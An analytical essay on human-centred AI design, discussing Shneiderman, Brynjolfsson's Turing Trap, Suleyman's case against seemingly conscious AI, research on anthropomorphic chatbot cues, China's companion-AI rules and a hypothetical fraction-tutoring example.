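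Both automatic and human control can go too far. The Boeing 737 MAX had an automatic system, MCAS, that relied on a single sensor. According to Shneiderman, its designers were so sure it couldn't fail that they left it out of the manual, and pilots weren't trained to override it. An ordinary car gives people too much control, because a drunk driver can start the engine. A breathalyser lock would prevent this.

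Shneiderman also objects to calling computers teammates or partners. He thinks designers who think of a computer as a colleague are less likely to take advantage of features that people lack, such as unusual sensors and displays full of information.

His framework works best when the important decisions are few and easy to separate, as they are with a camera. An AI agent that spends a day rewriting a company's software makes thousands of choices, and a person who checked them all would lose most of the benefit of using it. Control then has to mean setting the goal and the limits and being able to stop or undo the work, which is much weaker than the control a photographer has.

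### The Turing Trap

Brynjolfsson (2022), in *The Turing Trap*, makes an economic argument against too much imitation. A machine that does what workers already do is a substitute for them, while one that lets them do something new is a complement. This affects wages because an employer has no reason to pay more than the worker adds:

maximum pay = output with the worker − output without the worker

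Suppose a worker and a machine together produce $100 worth of goods an hour. If the machine is useless by itself, the worker adds $100 and can bargain for a large share of it. If the machine can produce $90 alone, the worker adds only $10 and can bargain for much less, even though the company produces the same amount.

A government could tax the owners of the machines and share out the money. Brynjolfsson accepts this, but points out that the recipients would be trapped, with little power to stop the payments from shrinking, because the economy would no longer need them. He compares this plan to free trade, where economists expected the winners to compensate the losers and the winners largely didn't. Workers also have some power because their employer can't take what they know out of their heads, but once that knowledge is in a trained model, a company can own and copy it.

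Imitating people is also an unambitious goal for AI. Brynjolfsson imagines that the mythical inventor Daedalus had automated every job in ancient Greece. The Greeks would have had unlimited free pots and tunics, and automated bloodletting when they fell ill, but their living standards would have been far below ours. Most of the value created since ancient times came from new products, and Brynjolfsson cites a count in which 60% of people now work in occupations that didn't exist in 1940.

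He thinks people automate too much anyway because it is convenient. Researchers know that a task is possible if humans already do it. Managers can swap in a machine for one task and measure the savings. American tax law adds to the incentive. In 2021 the top federal rate was 37% on wages and 20% on long-term capital gains, and only firms that employ people pay payroll taxes.

But the argument is about abilities, so it isn't a reason to prefer a machine that thinks unlike a person. Electronic calculators replaced the clerks who once did sums for a living, even though calculators work very differently from people.

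The line between substitutes and complements is also blurry, as Brynjolfsson admits in a note. A tool that lets one translator do the work of five complements that translator and may put the other four out of work. Whether it does depends on how much more translation customers buy when it gets cheaper. Jet engines made each pilot far more productive, but the number of pilots grew because people flew much more.

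His optimism about complements rests partly on how little AI could do at the time. He and two colleagues had studied 950 occupations and found none in which machine learning could do every task. Reading mammograms, for example, was one of 27 tasks in a radiologist's job. AI can do many more tasks now. The fewer tasks people still do better than AI, the harder it is to design a machine that needs their help.

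### "For people; not to be a person"

*Seemingly Conscious AI is Coming* (Suleyman, 2025) argues against building AI that seems to be a person. Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, lists eight features that would create this illusion: fluent language, an empathetic personality, memory, claims to have experiences, a sense of self, apparent desires, the ability to set goals and plan, and autonomy.

The ingredients reinforce each other. For example, if a chatbot says on Monday that it enjoyed a conversation and mentions that enjoyment again on Friday, it seems to have a past. People automatically attribute consciousness to things that talk and remember. Suleyman expects some users to become dependent on such systems and others to campaign for AI rights. He says there is no evidence that current models are conscious, but that the illusion of consciousness would still do harm.

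He wants AI companies to stop encouraging the idea and to build in reminders that users are talking to an AI. He thinks a model shouldn't claim to suffer or to feel shame or jealousy. But he would keep memory, planning and autonomy, with caveats, because they are useful, so his proposal would mainly change how a system presents itself.

Suleyman believes that seemingly conscious AI will exist only if somebody engineers it. In IBM's *How to stop AI from seeming conscious*, Francesca Rossi, who works on AI ethics at the company, replies that developers can create the illusion by accident when they combine features that they added because each was useful. Rossi's view seems more realistic, since customers want most of the features on Suleyman's list. Suleyman hopes to build the most "supportive AI companion imaginable", and it is hard to see how a companion could be very supportive without seeming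 to care.

A human-like manner is also hard to remove from ordinary chatbot text. In *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI*, Karami, Lutz and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,000 ChatGPT responses, along with answers to 100 prompts designed to draw out human-like language, and identified 17 kinds of human-like behaviour. The study doesn't show how common such behaviour is, because they defined it broadly enough to include apologies and chose half of the 2,000 responses for words such as "I" and "you". But even the disclaimer in one of their examples, which begins "As an AI language model, I can understand that", uses "I" and "understand".

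The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on artificial and human intelligence, objects that comparing people with machines can devalue people. If intelligence is only the ability to perform tasks, people might seem to be worth less when a machine performs those tasks better, and an unconscious patient might seem to be worth very little. The note bases human dignity on the belief that God created people in his image, but someone who doesn't share that belief can still agree that a person's worth doesn't depend on being useful.

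The note also warns that children who get used to chatbots may start to treat relationships as transactions and see teachers as "mere dispensers of information". This prediction is plausible but needs testing.

Pope Leo XIV's 2026 encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, is a little more favorable to AI with a human-like manner. In the extract *A valuable tool that requires vigilance*, Leo accepts that imitated advice and friendship can be "at times genuinely helpful", though they can also create the illusion of a relationship with a real person. NHPR's *Pope Leo takes aim at big tech in sweeping encyclical on AI* (2026) reports a further worry, that people who talk to chatbots may lose the desire to seek out other people.

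### How human-like cues affect users

Karami and colleagues summarise the benefits other researchers have claimed for human-like cues, including easier use, comfort and more trust. The claimed risks include dependence, oversharing and misplaced trust. Trust can be a benefit or a risk because it is good for users only when the system is trustworthy.

Labeling a system as AI may not be enough to prevent misplaced trust. Freire and colleagues coin the term "linguistic pareidolia" for seeing a mind in fluent text, much as people see faces in clouds. They suggest that this can persist even when users know they are talking to a computer. They also describe research that distinguishes perceiving agency in a mind, such as planning and self-control, from perceiving experience, such as pain and pleasure. Designers could therefore try to make a system look competent without suggesting that it has feelings.

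In the best-known trial of a human-like cue, reported in 2025, Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues studied 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to different kinds of conversation. At first, voice seemed better than text at reducing loneliness and dependence, but this advantage shrank among heavy users, especially with the neutral voice. In every group, heavier users tended to be lonelier and to socialise less with other people. But participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use.

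Human-like cues can also lead people to expect more than a system delivers. In a 2022 study drawing on a telecoms company's chat records and several experiments, Cammy Crolic and colleagues found that angry customers were less satisfied when the chatbot was more human-like, apparently because they expected more from it. Giving a chatbot a name and a friendly tone may therefore annoy angry customers, even if it helps calm ones.

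China directly regulates this kind of design through rules on human-like interaction services, which took effect on 15 July 2026. The Cyberspace Administration of China's December 2025 draft shows what worried regulators, though its details may have changed in the final version.

| Requirement in the draft | Concern |
|---|---|
| Tell users clearly that they are talking to an AI | Deception |
| Remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use | Dependence |
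| Make it easy to leave a companionship service | Manipulation |
| Have a person take over if a user talks about suicide | Immediate danger |
| Get a guardian's consent before offering emotional companionship to a child | Children's vulnerability |
| Do not imitate an elderly user's relatives | Exploitation of grief or confusion |

These requirements all concern how the service presents itself or treats its users. A company could meet them all whether or not its model's internal steps were human-like.

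### When likeness helps

People can cooperate more easily with a system whose concepts match theirs. If someone asks a household robot to be careful with fragile things, it helps if the robot groups wine glasses with eggs, as people do. People also know roughly what kinds of mistakes other people make. A manager knows to check a tired employee's figures for typos, but may not think to check whether a vision system relied on a watermark to classify an image.

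However, a system that makes the same mistakes as people is a poor check on them. Suppose a radiologist and a program each miss 10 tumours out of 100, and the hospital follows up any scan that either of them flags. The hospital still misses 10 tumours if both miss the same ones, but only about one if their mistakes are unrelated. So the hospital may want a program that uses concepts its doctors understand but makes different mistakes from theirs.

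Despite his warnings, Brynjolfsson gives two other reasons to pursue human-like AI. He thinks human-like intelligence copes better with unexpected problems than narrow technology does, and that building it would teach us about our own minds. A machine might achieve that flexibility in some other way, but its thinking would have to resemble ours to be a useful model of it.

Medical students often practise on actors, and an AI could play the patient more cheaply. It would need to behave like a real patient, whatever goes on inside it. Real patients forget doses, leave out embarrassing details and mention the important thing as they are leaving, so students would learn little from one who listed every symptom in textbook order. An ordinary assistant may be a poor choice for this role because post-training tends to make models less like typical people.

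For most other uses, understanding people matters more than behaving like them. An assistant helping with a tax return can recognise that its user is upset without acting upset itself. It is less clear whether training a model to behave less like a person also makes it worse at working out what people want. If it does, developers who train away human failings could make the assistant less helpful.

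### A tutor designed four ways

Suppose a pupil adds 1/2 and 1/3 by adding the tops and then the bottoms, and gets 2/5 instead of 5/6. A company could build a tutoring system with a human-like manner, human-like steps, both, or neither.

| | Follows a teacher's steps | Uses an unfamiliar method |
|---|---|---|
| Has a name and a voice | "Maya" warmly asks whether 2/5 is more or less than 1/2 | "Maya" praises the effort and offers a puzzle that raised the scores of pupils with similar answers |
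| Plain text | The same question appears on the screen | The same puzzle appears on the screen |

In the left-hand column, the system identifies the mistake and asks a question that exposes it, because a sum of positive numbers can't be smaller than any of them. A teacher can read the diagnosis and correct any error in it. In the right-hand column, the system chooses the puzzle from statistical patterns in many pupils' results. This method might teach better, but the teacher can't easily tell why the system chose that puzzle. The voice might persuade a bored child to continue, or encourage her to trust Maya more than she should.

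The company could measure each feature's effect separately by randomly assigning pupils to the four versions. Suppose the average scores on a later test are 70 for the version with both the voice and the teacher's steps, 64 with only the voice, 68 with only the steps, and 62 with neither. Then the voice adds 2 points and the teacher's steps add 6.

None of the four is automatically human-centred. The company could tune any of them either to maximise the time a child spends in the app or to improve what she can do on her own. A school could find out which goal the company chose by testing her a month later with the tutor switched off.

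The effect on teachers also depends on how the school uses the system. *Closer to Language than Steam* (2025) applies Brynjolfsson's argument to schools and suggests incentives for tools that help teachers personalise lessons rather than replace them. For example, the tutor could show the teacher that nine pupils are adding the bottoms of fractions, so that she can take them aside. *Rethinking Generative AI Literacy* (2026) uses Shneiderman's two dimensions similarly to argue that schools don't have to choose between banning AI and surrendering their judgement to it, as long as teachers keep control of important decisions.

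The plain version that follows a teacher's steps seems the safest place to start because the teacher can check it and the child is less likely to mistake it for a friend. Given the test results above, a school might reasonably decide that two extra points don't justify the risks of the voice.

The tutor needs a good model of the pupil's thinking, but it mustn't think the same way, or it would also answer 2/5. A simulated pupil for training teachers, by contrast, should answer 2/5 and then make the same mistake with 1/4 + 1/2, answering 2/6. If it gets everything right after one hint, trainee teachers will be unprepared for a real class.

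### Whose interests count?

Some people object to putting humans at the centre at all, because other beings have interests too. Suppose a company carefully consults farmers and shoppers when designing a system to manage a dairy herd. The system might raise milk yields and lower prices while making the cows lame. Everyone the designers consulted could still be satisfied, because they couldn't consult the cows.

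A human-centred designer can reply that people care about animals, so the welfare of the cows is a human concern. But this protects cows only while people care about them. A better reply is that human-centred design determines a system's purpose, and ethics limits how the system may achieve it. The dairy system can exist to help farmers and still have to keep lameness below a level that a vet sets.

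Two of the strongest advocates of putting people first accept something like this. The Vatican note rejects a "distorted anthropocentrism" in which people try to extract everything possible from the world, says created things have value beyond their usefulness, and criticises the amount of energy and water AI consumes. Suleyman wants to protect the wellbeing and rights of animals and the natural environment as well as humans.

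He calls research on "model welfare", the idea that AI systems might deserve moral consideration, "premature, and frankly dangerous". His reasons mostly concern what would happen if people believed that AI was conscious. They would apply whether or not the belief was true, so they are not evidence that it is false. He accepts that consciousness can't be observed directly, even in another person.

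His rule against claims of suffering would also remove one possible sign of suffering. Such claims would be poor evidence anyway, because a model that learned from human writing could complain convincingly without feeling anything. Researchers will need evidence other than a future system's own statements to determine whether it can suffer, and a company could fund that research while still selling a tutor that never pretends to have feelings.
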